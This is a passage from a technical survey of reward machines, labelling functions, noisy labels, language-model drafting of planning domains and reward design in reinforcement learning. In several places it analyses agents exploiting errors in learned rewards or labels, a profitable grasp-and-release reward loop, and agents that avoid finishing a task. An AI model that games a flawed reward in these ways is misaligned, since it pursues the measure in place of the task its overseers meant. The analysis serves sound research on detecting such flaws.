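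*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* reports a similar result with a learned reward. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the rewards for whole tasks in DrawerWorld, a simulation of a robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. Agents trained on these predictions earned high predicted returns but almost no return under the true labels. This network predicted rewards without first predicting labels, but an agent can also exploit the errors of a learned labelling function.

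### Losing track of the task

Label errors can cause failures even when the reward is right. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training agents with perfect labels and reward machines and then corrupting the labels. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the agent reads in one room which symbol to collect elsewhere. The agent can see only the room it is in, so it needs the reward machine to keep track of what has happened.

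At each step, with a probability called the noise level, the researchers picked one of the events in the label and either removed it or replaced it with a random one. They trained ten agents in each environment and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The average success rates were:

| Noise level | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
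| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Random labelling errors lowered the success rate only slightly in SymbolWorld, but all the failures came from agents that went to the wrong symbol. If an error changes the instruction when the agent first reads it, the reward machine moves to the state for a different task, and the agent pursues that task even if every later label is correct. Random errors rarely occur at that step, which helps explain the small drop, but an adversary could target it. The test also had no errors tied to particular places, and it never added a false event without removing a true one.

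These agents treated every label as a fact. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would do better by tracking its uncertainty. They explain the options with a mining robot on a small grid that earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, or fool's gold. The robot knows where it is but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. The reward machine has one state for "no gold yet" and another for "has gold", and the robot has to work out which state it is in.

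The Naive method treats the more likely label as fact. One of the pyrite cells has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold, so when the robot digs there, the method records that the robot has gold. The robot then goes to the depot and receives nothing. Each estimate of the machine's state depends on the previous one, so a single error can affect the rest of the episode.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. After each step it considers every state u′ the machine might have been in and every set of labels σ that might now hold. It multiplies their probabilities, and adds the result to the state u that the machine moves to from u′ when it reads σ:

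P(u now) = Σ P(u′ before) × P(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) that lead to u

This looks like a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it fails when the robot digs in the same cell twice. The other pyrite cell has an estimate of 0.3. After one dig there, the method gives a probability of 0.3 that the robot has gold. At the second dig, it takes the remaining 0.7 and moves 30% of that across as well, which gives

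0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

Digging again in the 0.3 cell should leave the probability at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, and another dig provides no new evidence. The formula instead treats each dig as a fresh draw, so it gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, or about 0.97 after ten. It would be right for digs in different cells with independent contents. For example, one dig in the 0.3 cell and one in the 0.6 cell give 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

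Temporal dependency modelling estimates the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, which avoids the problem. In the mining example, Li and colleagues did this by updating the probability only the first time the robot digs in a cell. That rule is hard to apply when the robot never sees exactly the same image twice. In larger environments, they therefore trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, on histories paired with the machine's true state.

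Independent updating also can't revise an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. Suppose a fluent keeps one value for the whole episode, true or false with equal probability, and the reward machine moves permanently from u₀ to u₁ if the fluent is true. After an uninformative first observation, the method gives u₁ a probability of 0.5. If the next observation reveals that the fluent is false, that probability should fall to zero, but the method can't lower it because the machine has no transition out of u₁. Li and colleagues prove that only temporal dependency modelling can always represent the correct probabilities when the agent can't see the full state.

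### How the errors affected trained agents

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the mining grid and in three harder environments:

- **Traffic Light:** an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and bring it home. It receives a penalty on its return if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forward only.
- **Kitchen:** an agent has to make sure that three chores are done and then leave the house. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, and the agent can't see which ones do until it enters the kitchen.
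- **Colour Matching:** a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches an instruction, then enter a portal.

For each of the three environments, they collected 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels and used them to train the models that estimate labels or machine states. That came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they also kept training the models on new data from the agent, so the results there don't show that 2,000 episodes are enough.

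The methods led to different behaviour in the first three environments:

| | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

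The agent that reverses through the junction can't see the light. The probability that the light is red is usually below one half, so the Naive method records no violation. In Kitchen, independent updating repeats the mining error by counting the 1/3 chance that a chore was already done as new evidence at every step outside the kitchen. After t steps, its probability that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or 98% after ten steps, so the agent has no reason to go in. The Naive method assumes that all the chores still need doing. This is often wrong, but it leads the agent to enter the kitchen, where it can check.

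The rewards in these experiments were correct, so the faults came only from tracking. With temporal dependency modelling, agents did about as well as agents with access to the true labels. An agent with a recurrent network but no information about the reward machine made little progress in any of the larger environments. In principle it could have done as well, since the label estimates add no information to the history, but in practice the reward machine's structure made the tasks learnable.

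All three methods worked in Colour Matching, although only temporal dependency modelling estimated the machine's state accurately on random test episodes. Most of the uncertainty in this task arises when the car is near the distance at which it counts as touching the pillar, and the trained agents could avoid it by driving closer. So an agent can sometimes learn to avoid situations where its labels are unreliable, if the reward is correct.

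The best method needs a model trained on the states of one particular reward machine, so a taskable agent needs a new model for each new task. Naive tracking and independent updating use only the labels, and the same labels work for any task the vocabulary can express.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a labelling function for Traffic Light. They gave it a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the red triangle, which marks the agent. On recorded episodes, Naive tracking and independent updating were nearly as accurate with GPT-4o's answers as with a classifier trained on true labels. This is encouraging for simple visual facts, but the question was easy and the picture was a clean drawing, so it gives little evidence about cluttered camera images. The researchers also did not train an agent with these labels.

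### Learning with less information

Li and colleagues assumed that the agent receives true rewards during training, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a real robot, a person or a system has to determine whether each task was done. Later work relaxes different parts of this assumption.

Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, learns the reward machine from noisy labels and a reliable signal of whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. A human supervisor could provide that signal. For each recorded episode, Prob-IRM draws ten possible versions of what happened, according to the label probabilities. A logic-based learning program then searches for a small reward machine that accounts for most of these versions. It can ignore unlikely versions that would make the machine too complicated. While acting, the agent tracks its progress by independent belief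 updating. Its reward at each step is the increase in the probability that it has completed the task, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed for good.

The main experiments used sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of the sensor's detections are real. With two coffee cells among 108, a sensor needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% to reach that level, so it is wrong in only about 0.5% of its readings. In most of these tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy.

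Under these conditions, Prob-IRM learned all three OfficeWorld tasks at confidences of 1.0 and 0.9, and performed nearly as well as agents given a correct hand-written reward machine. At 0.8 it still solved the two coffee tasks, but did worse at visiting A, B, C and D in order because of one difficult set of maps. It also solved three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls. An earlier method that learns reward machines without allowing for noise did well on the OfficeWorld tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

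With a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. Prob-IRM needs some episodes in which every label is correct, and these become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the machine that Prob-IRM learned did better than the correct hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, every step slightly raised the probability that the agent had already collected the coffee and reached the office, the same build-up of small errors as in the 63% calculation. The system ends an episode once the probability of having finished or failed reaches 0.5, so some episodes ended too early. The probability grew more slowly in the learned machine.

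Prob-IRM also has the repeated-digging problem. If the agent stays at a coffee machine for three steps with the 99% sensor, the estimated probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, even though there is no new evidence. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but the Kitchen result is a reason to doubt that this holds in every environment.

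*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* describes agents that receive no true rewards. The researchers first trained a labelling function on a fixed set of labelled recordings. They then gave the agent a reward machine for a new task and used the learned labels to determine its reward and track its progress. In GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes, the training data came from 5,000 random episodes of 100 steps. In DrawerWorld, it came from 350 recordings in which the researchers controlled the gripper by hand. Hand-written code labelled both datasets, so the experiments didn't test the effect of human labelling mistakes.

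The researchers scored the finished agents with the true labels. In GeoGrid, the agents completed a three-object sequence every time, and a six-object task with strict ordering rules 94% of the time. In DrawerWorld, they held up a red box for an average of 1,538 steps, compared with 736 in the best recording. They did less well at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, with a score of 0.61 out of 1. They also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed the gripper deliberately handling more than one box.

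Agents trained with the network that predicted rewards for whole tasks scored zero or below on every task, even though that network had learned from the same recordings. This is probably because the data contained few or no successful examples of whole tasks but many examples of single facts, such as a drawer being open. The result is good evidence that learning a small vocabulary of fluents takes less data than learning each task separately. But it comes from two simulations with clean labels, and training can still reward the agent for exploiting any remaining prediction errors.

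*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* does not use a separate labelling function. Each transition in the machine carries a formula over the raw state, such as 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where an ordinary reward machine would have a label such as "office". Agents using a hand-written machine of this kind got exactly the same results as agents using an ordinary reward machine with matching labels.

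A program can also learn the machine. It starts with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, the program saves the episode and searches for the smallest machine that agrees with all the saved episodes. The user can supply the formulas or let the program find the limits of each range. In a discrete version of OfficeWorld, the learned machines gave the right rewards on every possible episode. In a continuous version, one learned boundary was off by about 0.002, and the agents performed well but not optimally.

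This approach suits environments whose states are already meaningful numbers. A camera image has no variable for the robot's position, so someone would still have to train a model to extract it. Learning the machine also requires true rewards from the environment. And a planner needs named fluents that many tasks can share, but the formulas inside a single task's machine don't provide them.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) assume neither labels nor rewards and start from the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different states of its reward machine. A solver then searches for labels and a machine that fit all such pairs. The researchers prove that histories of up to |S|u² steps are sufficient,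 where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a 108-cell grid and four machine states, that is 1,728 steps. The resulting labels are only numbers, so a person would have to work out what each one means before using it to write a new goal.

### Testing a labelling function

The first test is to compare the labels with the truth on episodes not used in training. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a function that always outputs "not at the office" is right in 107 of 108 cells. It is better to measure, for each fluent, how many detections are real and how many real events the function detects, as Li and colleagues did.

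If the labels will determine the reward, false goal labels need the most attention. Keeping the chance of one below 1% in a 100-step episode requires an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in n independent steps, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The engineer would therefore need about 30,000 steps without a false goal label, and more in practice because neighbouring steps tend to share errors. Li and colleagues' test set for Traffic Light had 100 episodes, or roughly 5,000 steps, which is too few to establish a rate that low.

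An engineer should also sort the errors by place, object and viewing angle. In the earlier example, one cell was mistaken for an office on one visit in five. These errors occurred in only 0.2% of steps, but they changed the best policy. Sorting the errors by cell would reveal the problem immediately.

If the labels will be used to track progress, the engineer can run the whole tracking method on recorded episodes and check how much probability it assigns to the true state of the reward machine. The recordings should include repeated visits and long waits, since these inflated the probabilities in the mining and Kitchen examples. Nodari and Cerutti's procedure for corrupting labels can then show how quickly a trained agent fails as the errors increase. The test would be stronger if it also included errors that always occur in the same place and errors on the few steps that decide what the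 agent does next.

Tests have to continue during training, because the agent's behaviour changes which observations the labelling function receives. A function that did well on random episodes may do badly in places that only a skilled agent reaches. Prob-IRM, by Parac and colleagues, includes such a check. At the end of each episode, it compares the estimated probabilities of success, failure and neither with the true outcome. If the average error gets too large, it learns a new reward machine.

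It takes less work for a person to review a random sample of the episodes that the labels count as successes. If half of those episodes are false successes, the chance that ten reviewed episodes are all real is less than 1 in 1,000. If only 5% are false, the person has to review about 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The person can add any false successes they find to the classifier's training data. The agent then has to train further with the corrected labels, and the person has to review a new sample, because the agent may have found a different error to exploit.

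## Having a language model draft the specification

The domain model, the goals and the labelling function all take expert work. A language model can draft each one from a plain English description, leaving the expert to check it. A program can do part of the checking, but it misses many mistakes.

### What to ask for and how to check it

| Draft | What a program can check | What can still be wrong |
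|---|---|---|
| Domain model | It parses, and a planner finds plans in it | A missing or invented precondition or effect |
| Goal and initial state | They use the domain's fluents, and a planner reaches the goal | The goal describes a different task from the one the user wanted |
| Labelling code | It runs in a simulator and gives the right labels in known states | Labels in states that nobody tested |
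| Reward machine | Its states and transitions are well formed, and no loop earns a net reward | The steps or their order |

Language models can also write ordinary numerical reward code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes two systems that do this, Text2Reward and Eureka.

Researchers usually run the easiest checks first. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), a validator checks the syntax of each generated file, a planner tries to solve it, and human experts review it. The human review is hard to automate because a domain can have several correct versions, and a language model often uses different names from those in the reference solution.

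### A wrong domain that still produces plans

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) grades generated planning files by whether they are parsable, solvable and equivalent to a correct reference. A file can easily pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose a language model writes the OfficeWorld delivery action like this:

```
(:action deliver-coffee
  :precondition (have-coffee)
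  :effect (and (delivered-coffee) (at-office)))
```

The deliver-coffee action should also make have-coffee false, but this draft lacks that effect, which is called a delete effect because it removes a fluent. The file still parses, and for an ordinary delivery the planner returns the correct plan, get-coffee followed by deliver-coffee.

Suppose the user wants the robot to deliver one coffee and finish with another in hand. The goal is ⟨{delivered-coffee, have-coffee}, ∅⟩. The planner returns the same two steps, because in the faulty domain the robot still has the coffee it delivered. A plan validator, which replays a plan to check whether it reaches the goal, also accepts the plan because it uses the same domain. The real robot would be in the office empty-handed, one step short of the goal.

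*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test, which requires a correct reference domain. Feasibility is the success rate of plans from the generated domain when run in the reference domain, and interpretability is the success rate of reference plans when run in the generated domain. The feasibility test catches the coffee error because the two-step plan fails in the correct domain. The interpretability test misses it because the correct plan (get-coffee, deliver-coffee, get-coffee) also reaches the goal in the faulty domain.

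Omitting a precondition never makes a correct plan invalid, and neither does omitting a delete effect, unless a precondition or the goal requires some fluent to be false. Incomplete drafts therefore tend to accept plans that are actually invalid, and should do better on interpretability than on feasibility. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in their generated domains.

An engineer who needs a new domain usually has no reference domain to compare it with. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) instead gives the language model feedback based on known plans and on landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. For the coffee error, an example plan that should fail would be more useful than one that should work.

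In *UniDomain* (2025), a language model writes test problems of increasing difficulty. It is given the predicates but not the actions, so it can't adjust the problems to suit mistakes in the actions. Another language model then judges whether the plan for the hardest solvable problem makes physical sense. The most direct test is to run the plan in a simulator, which would show that the robot's hand is empty. *PDDLCoder* (2026) provides executable environments for its planning domains, and does not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals.

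### How accurate generated domains are

LLM-DMGR, the system in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, starts with each action's name, its parameters and an English description of what it changes. A grammar parser extracts relations such as (robot, equip, gripper), and two databases of word meanings add detail. The language model then drafts the actions one at a time. A rule-based program checks for syntax errors, while a language model checks for inconsistencies, such as using both tile-clear and tile-free for the same fact.

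Several planners then try to solve one problem in the finished domain. If any planner finds a plan, the process stops. If they all fail, a group of language-model agents debates what to change and the system drafts the domain again, for at most three drafts in total. The faulty coffee domain would pass this check if the problem were an ordinary delivery.

The researchers tested the system on ten standard planning domains, with ten new problems in each, and averaged three runs. The solving rate is the share of problems for which a planner found a plan in the generated domain:

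| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by the language model | 53% | 71% |
| Best competing method | 89% | 86% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects (109), was by far the hardest. LLM-DMGR solved 47% of the Barman problems with DeepSeek and 33% with GPT-5-mini, and no other method solved any.

The researchers also measured what share of the true preconditions and effects appeared in the drafts. A language model proposed the matches, and two of the researchers verified them. On average the drafts contained 97% to 99%, but this score does not penalize invented preconditions and effects.

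A more accurate draft does not always let planners solve more problems. In the Movie domain, the drafts had only 85% of the true effects, yet planners solved every problem. In Barman, GPT-5-mini's drafts had 93% of the preconditions and 92% of the effects, but planners solved only a third of the problems. A high solving rate is therefore weak evidence that a domain is correct, and a few errors can be enough to make planners fail on most problems.

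SPAR, a system by Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to write planning domains for drones that deliver parcels, water plants or monitor forest fires. It also writes one action at a time, and it shows the model a similar action from another domain. A syntax checker sends errors back to the model for correction, and the researchers fixed by hand any that remained after the last attempt. Planners then solved 95.19% of 270 problems across 30 domains.

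Huang and colleagues warn that a solved problem shows only that the generated logic leads from start to goal, and their results support the warning. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding only step-by-step reasoning to a basic prompt raised the solving rate but slightly lowered feasibility and interpretability.

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar et al., 2026) describes a system that applies repair routines to a draft until a validator accepts a plan. The system succeeded on 94.9% of the problems from the PlanBench benchmark, where success means that the plan is valid in the domain and problem the system itself wrote. One of the 21 routines adds initial facts that the English description seems to imply. Adding a false fact can make an unsolvable problem solvable, so such repairs can raise the success rate while making the planning model less accurate.

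### Drafting only the goal

Users of a taskable environment write many goals, so a translator from English would be most useful for writing goals. Early results were poor. According to *Planetarium* (2024), 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem descriptions looked valid but only 24.8% were correct.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a correct domain and asked it to write the objects, the initial state and the goal. Their system accepted a file if it parsed and used the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner solved it, a validator approved the plan, and a language-model critic judged that the file matched the description. If any check failed, the model received feedback and could try again, up to three attempts in all. With one worked example in the prompt, the results were:

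| Problems | Accepted by every check | Matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium problems | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Problems with numbers or durations | 73.3% | 6.7% |

A file that differs from the reference may still be correct, so the second column understates accuracy. To check how reliable the critic was, the researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand. They judged 17 faithful to the description, and the critic had accepted 9 of these. It had also accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. The critic was hardly better than chance at telling faithful outputs from unfaithful ones, although the sample is small.

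Feedback could also make a draft worse. In one group of domains, the share of files matching the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after repair. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and more variable accuracy.

An agent in a taskable environment should make fewer errors of this kind. Many of the errors Rosa and colleagues found were in initial states, but here the labelling function supplies the initial state, so the language model only has to write two short lists of fluents.

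### ARM-FM: drafting a whole reward machine

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft the whole specification for a task. The model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment, and writes a reward machine, Python code for the labels, and an English instruction for each state of the machine.

Drafting alternates between a generator prompt and a critic prompt. The generator prompt is a request for the smallest machine that rewards progress towards the goal. The machine's events must be conditions that are true or false in the environment, such as "has the key", not raw commands such as "pick up". In response to the critic prompt, a model looks for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, then either lists changes or approves the draft. A person can take over as critic in any round. A similar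 pair of prompts is used for the labelling code.

In the DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. GPT-4o wrote this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | The agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | The door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | The agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | The agent is on the goal square | u₃ | 1.0 |

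The third row cancels the reward for the key if the agent drops it, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. The labelling code reads the simulator's variables, which a real robot wouldn't have. For example, the "has the key" function checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key".

The instruction for each state helps the agent reuse skills. A separate model turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent's policy receives this embedding along with its observation. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so practice at one can help with the other. Illanes and colleagues' map α lets two actions share a skill only if an engineer gives them the same stopping condition. Embeddings allow partial sharing, and nobody has to decide in advance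 which skills are alike.

### What the ARM-FM agents learned

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the method in four sets of environments and averaged the results of three training runs with different random seeds. DQN, PPO, SAC and Rainbow are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Environments | Tasks | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Find keys, open doors and reach a room or object | DQN alone, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the moves | Near-perfect reward on the three hardest tasks, where the others made no progress |
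| Craftium | Collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in a 3D world like Minecraft | PPO alone | Consistently completed the sequence, while PPO alone made minimal progress |
| Meta-World | Move objects with a robot arm | SAC with a reward only for success | Higher success rates on most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Learn up to ten tasks at once | Rainbow without the machine's rewards, the embeddings or both | Only the full method kept a high success rate with ten tasks |

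In a further demonstration, an agent trained on two XLand-MiniGrid tasks completed a third, made up of familiar subtasks, without more training.

In the first three sets of environments, the competing agents received no rewards for completing subtasks. No experiment included a reward machine written by an expert. The results are good evidence that the generated rewards helped agents learn, but they don't show whether an expert would have written better ones.

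People also corrected some of the machines. In one MiniGrid task, the first draft didn't cover what happens if the agent drops its key. In another, a person advised the model to add rewards for passing through doors or entering rooms. In Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards. The researchers report that the DoorKey and Craftium machines needed no corrections.

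All these agents received the environment's own reward for completing the task as well as the machine's rewards, so a flawed machine could slow or distract an agent but would not remove the reward for the real task. In a taskable environment, a new goal has no such reward, so an error in a generated goal or machine would change what the agent learns to do.

### Errors in the published machines

Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that adding the machine's rewards doesn't change which policy is best, as long as no loop of states has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. The published Meta-World machine doesn't meet these conditions, although they state that all their machines do. It gives 0.20 when the gripper gets near the object and 0.40 when it grasps the object, and subtracts 0.40 when the gripper lets go. Letting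 go returns the machine to its first state, so the agent gains 0.20 each time it approaches, grasps and releases the object. Ignoring discounting, twelve rounds add up to 2.40, more than the 2.30 the machine gives for taking a grasped object to its destination.

The published Craftium machine declares four states but has a transition to a fifth. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the first state, where the machine has no transitions for those events. As written, it gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards. The agent still learned the whole sequence, so the experiment probably used a different version.

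The labelling code also has weak points. In a task with two locked doors, the function for "entered the goal room" tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns, which works only if the room is there. A short program could find the undeclared state, the misplaced rewards and the profitable loop without any training, but someone would have to run the code on maps with different layouts to find the fault in the room test.

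### Testing generated machines in bulk

To measure reliability, Creus Castanver and colleagues had open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write reward machines, instructions and labelling code for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models produced correct drafts more often, with Qwen3-32B among the best. Mistral-Small was better at writing reward machines than at writing code.

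Another language model, Qwen3-30B, decided which drafts were correct, and no person edited any of them. The trend with size is plausible, but the scores depend on a judge from the same family as one of the best performers. The critic that Rosa and colleagues audited performed poorly, which is another reason for caution, although it was a different model with a different task.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) compared generated machines with ones written by experts. They gave Gemma-4-31B twelve task descriptions, ten times each. The model first chose one set of fluents for all the tasks in an environment, then wrote the machines. In 114 of the 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to the expert's, meaning that both respond the same way to every sequence of labels. The other six were malformed, which a parser can detect. This comparison provides much stronger evidence than a language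 model's verdict, at least for tasks that a sentence can describe, such as "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box".

The agents in this study trained with the expert-written machines, so their success rates don't measure how well the generated ones work. They do show a benefit of dividing up the task. A vision-language model supplied labels for single facts, and an agent trained with these labels and a reward machine put a cube in a drawer in 87% of attempts. When the same model judged only whether the whole task was complete, the success rate was 2%.

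### Naming skills that the agent has discovered

A language model can also name skills after the agent has found them. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a planner. An engineer supplies the fluents and the labelling function but no symbolic actions. The agent explores at random until its labels change, and the system turns each new kind of change into a symbolic action with preconditions and effects. A planner looks for a sequence of these actions that earns more reward than the previous plan, and the agent trains an option for each action in the sequence.

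Building the domain this way would avoid the coffee error. When the robot delivers coffee, the labels show have-coffee becoming false, so the recorded action includes the delete effect.

The language model receives the labels from before and after each option and returns a name, such as act(coffee, office) for a walk from the coffee machine to the office. If the option succeeds often enough, the system stores its policy under that name. When a later option gets the same name, the agent can reuse the stored policy. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbs from one ladder to another both with and without a key. The two options have different preconditions, but the language model gave them the same name, so the agent didn't have to learn the climb twice.

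The language model also translates warnings. When a user asks the agent not to bump into plants or the printer, the model extracts the two objects, and the system looks up the fluents for them. A reward machine then gives a penalty and ends the attempt whenever one of those fluents becomes true. Because the penalty comes only after a collision, it discourages collisions but doesn't prevent them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent told not to touch a stone kept touching it until about 1.5 million steps into training.

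In OfficeWorld, agents learned new tasks faster than with SORL, an earlier system that discovers options without naming them. Agents that had already learned simpler tasks also had fewer collisions on a harder one. But SORL was the only comparison, and the naming problem was easy enough that an engineer could have replaced the language model with a small table, since the prompt explained the four fluents and allowed only three starting points and three end points. The approach would be more useful in an environment with hundreds of skills, where nobody could list the names in advance, but the experiments didn't include one.

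## Deriving a reward from the symbolic goal

A user's goal is two lists of fluents, but a learning algorithm requires a numerical reward after every action. Illanes and colleagues provide one by changing the environment's Markov decision process so that the task ends in any state that satisfies the goal, and the agent receives a bonus R for getting there. Everywhere else, the agent still receives the environment's own reward r. With some ordinary-looking choices of r, R and the discount factor γ, the agent never goes to the goal.

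### The modified decision process

A goal state is any low-level state whose labels satisfy the goal. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the new reward r_G(s, a, s′) is:

- R + r(s, a, s′) if s′ is a goal state and s′ ≠ s
- 0 if s′ is a goal state and s′ = s
- r(s, a, s′) otherwise

The new transition probability p_G(s′|s, a) is:

- 0 if s is a goal state and s′ ≠ s
- 1 if s is a goal state and s′ = s
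- p(s′|s, a) otherwise

Suppose the task is to deliver coffee, and the robot is holding coffee in the cell next to the office. Its last step gives a reward of R − 1, which is the bonus R plus the usual step reward of −1. After that, every action leaves the robot where it is and gives a reward of 0.

The reward function works only if the transitions are changed so that the robot cannot leave a goal state. Delivered-coffee stays true after the delivery, so every state the robot could move to next is also a goal state, and without the change r_G would give the reward R again at each step. A program can get the same effect by ending the episode when the robot reaches a goal state.

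### Three settings that pursue the goal

Illanes and colleagues identify three combinations of r, γ and R under which the best policy pursues the user's goal:

| Setting | r | γ | R | Stated result for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted costs | Negative for every move | 1 | 0 | Reaches the goal with probability 1, at the lowest expected cost |
| Discounted bonus | 0 | Below 1 | 1 | Reaches the goal with probability 1, in the fewest expected steps |
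| Undiscounted bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | Has the highest possible probability of reaching the goal |

The results for undiscounted costs and the discounted bonus assume that at least one proper policy exists. A policy is proper if following it leads the agent to a goal state with probability 1 from every state. The term comes from work on stochastic shortest path problems, where an agent whose moves may have random outcomes tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost. In OfficeWorld, moving at random is a proper policy for "deliver coffee" because the robot will eventually reach a coffee machine and then the office. Walking into the same wall forever is not a proper policy because the robot never delivers the coffee.

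With undiscounted costs, an improper policy has some chance q of never reaching the goal from some state. If the minimum cost of a move is c, the expected cost after n steps is at least qcn, which grows without limit. A proper policy has a finite expected cost. In an environment with N states, it has at least some fixed chance p of reaching the goal within any N steps, so it needs at most N/p steps on average. Every proper policy is therefore better than every improper one, and the best proper policy is the one with the lowest expected cost. Adding a bonus for reaching the goal would not change which policy is best, because every proper policy would receive it exactly once.

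This argument fails if the agent can loop forever through moves that cost nothing. A more general theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), restated in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026), allows some zero-cost moves, provided that every improper policy has a return of minus infinity from at least one state. That condition is hard to verify, as Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) point out in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, so most solvers require every move to have a positive cost. An engineer can meet this requirement by adding a small cost to each zero-cost move, as in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020).

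With the discounted bonus, an agent that reaches the goal on its kth step gets a return of γᵏ⁻¹, and an agent that never reaches it gets 0. If a proper policy exists, the goal can be reached from every state, so the best possible return is above zero everywhere. An optimal policy therefore has some chance of reaching the goal from every state, so in a finite environment it eventually does so with probability 1. The claim about expected steps doesn't follow from this argument.

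The undiscounted bonus is the simplest case. A run has a return of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal. This case doesn't require a proper policy to exist.

### Agents that prefer not to finish

Outside these settings, an agent may earn more by staying away from the goal. Suppose an engineer pays the robot 0.1 for every step that avoids the decorations, with γ = 0.99 and R = 1. A robot that wanders safely forever has a return of

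0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Reaching the goal ends these step rewards. Even a robot next to the goal would get only 1.1 for stepping onto it, so the best policy is to keep wandering. For a step reward of c, finishing is better only when the bonus exceeds γc/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 here. At γ = 1, the total reward from wandering is unlimited, so no finite bonus is large enough.

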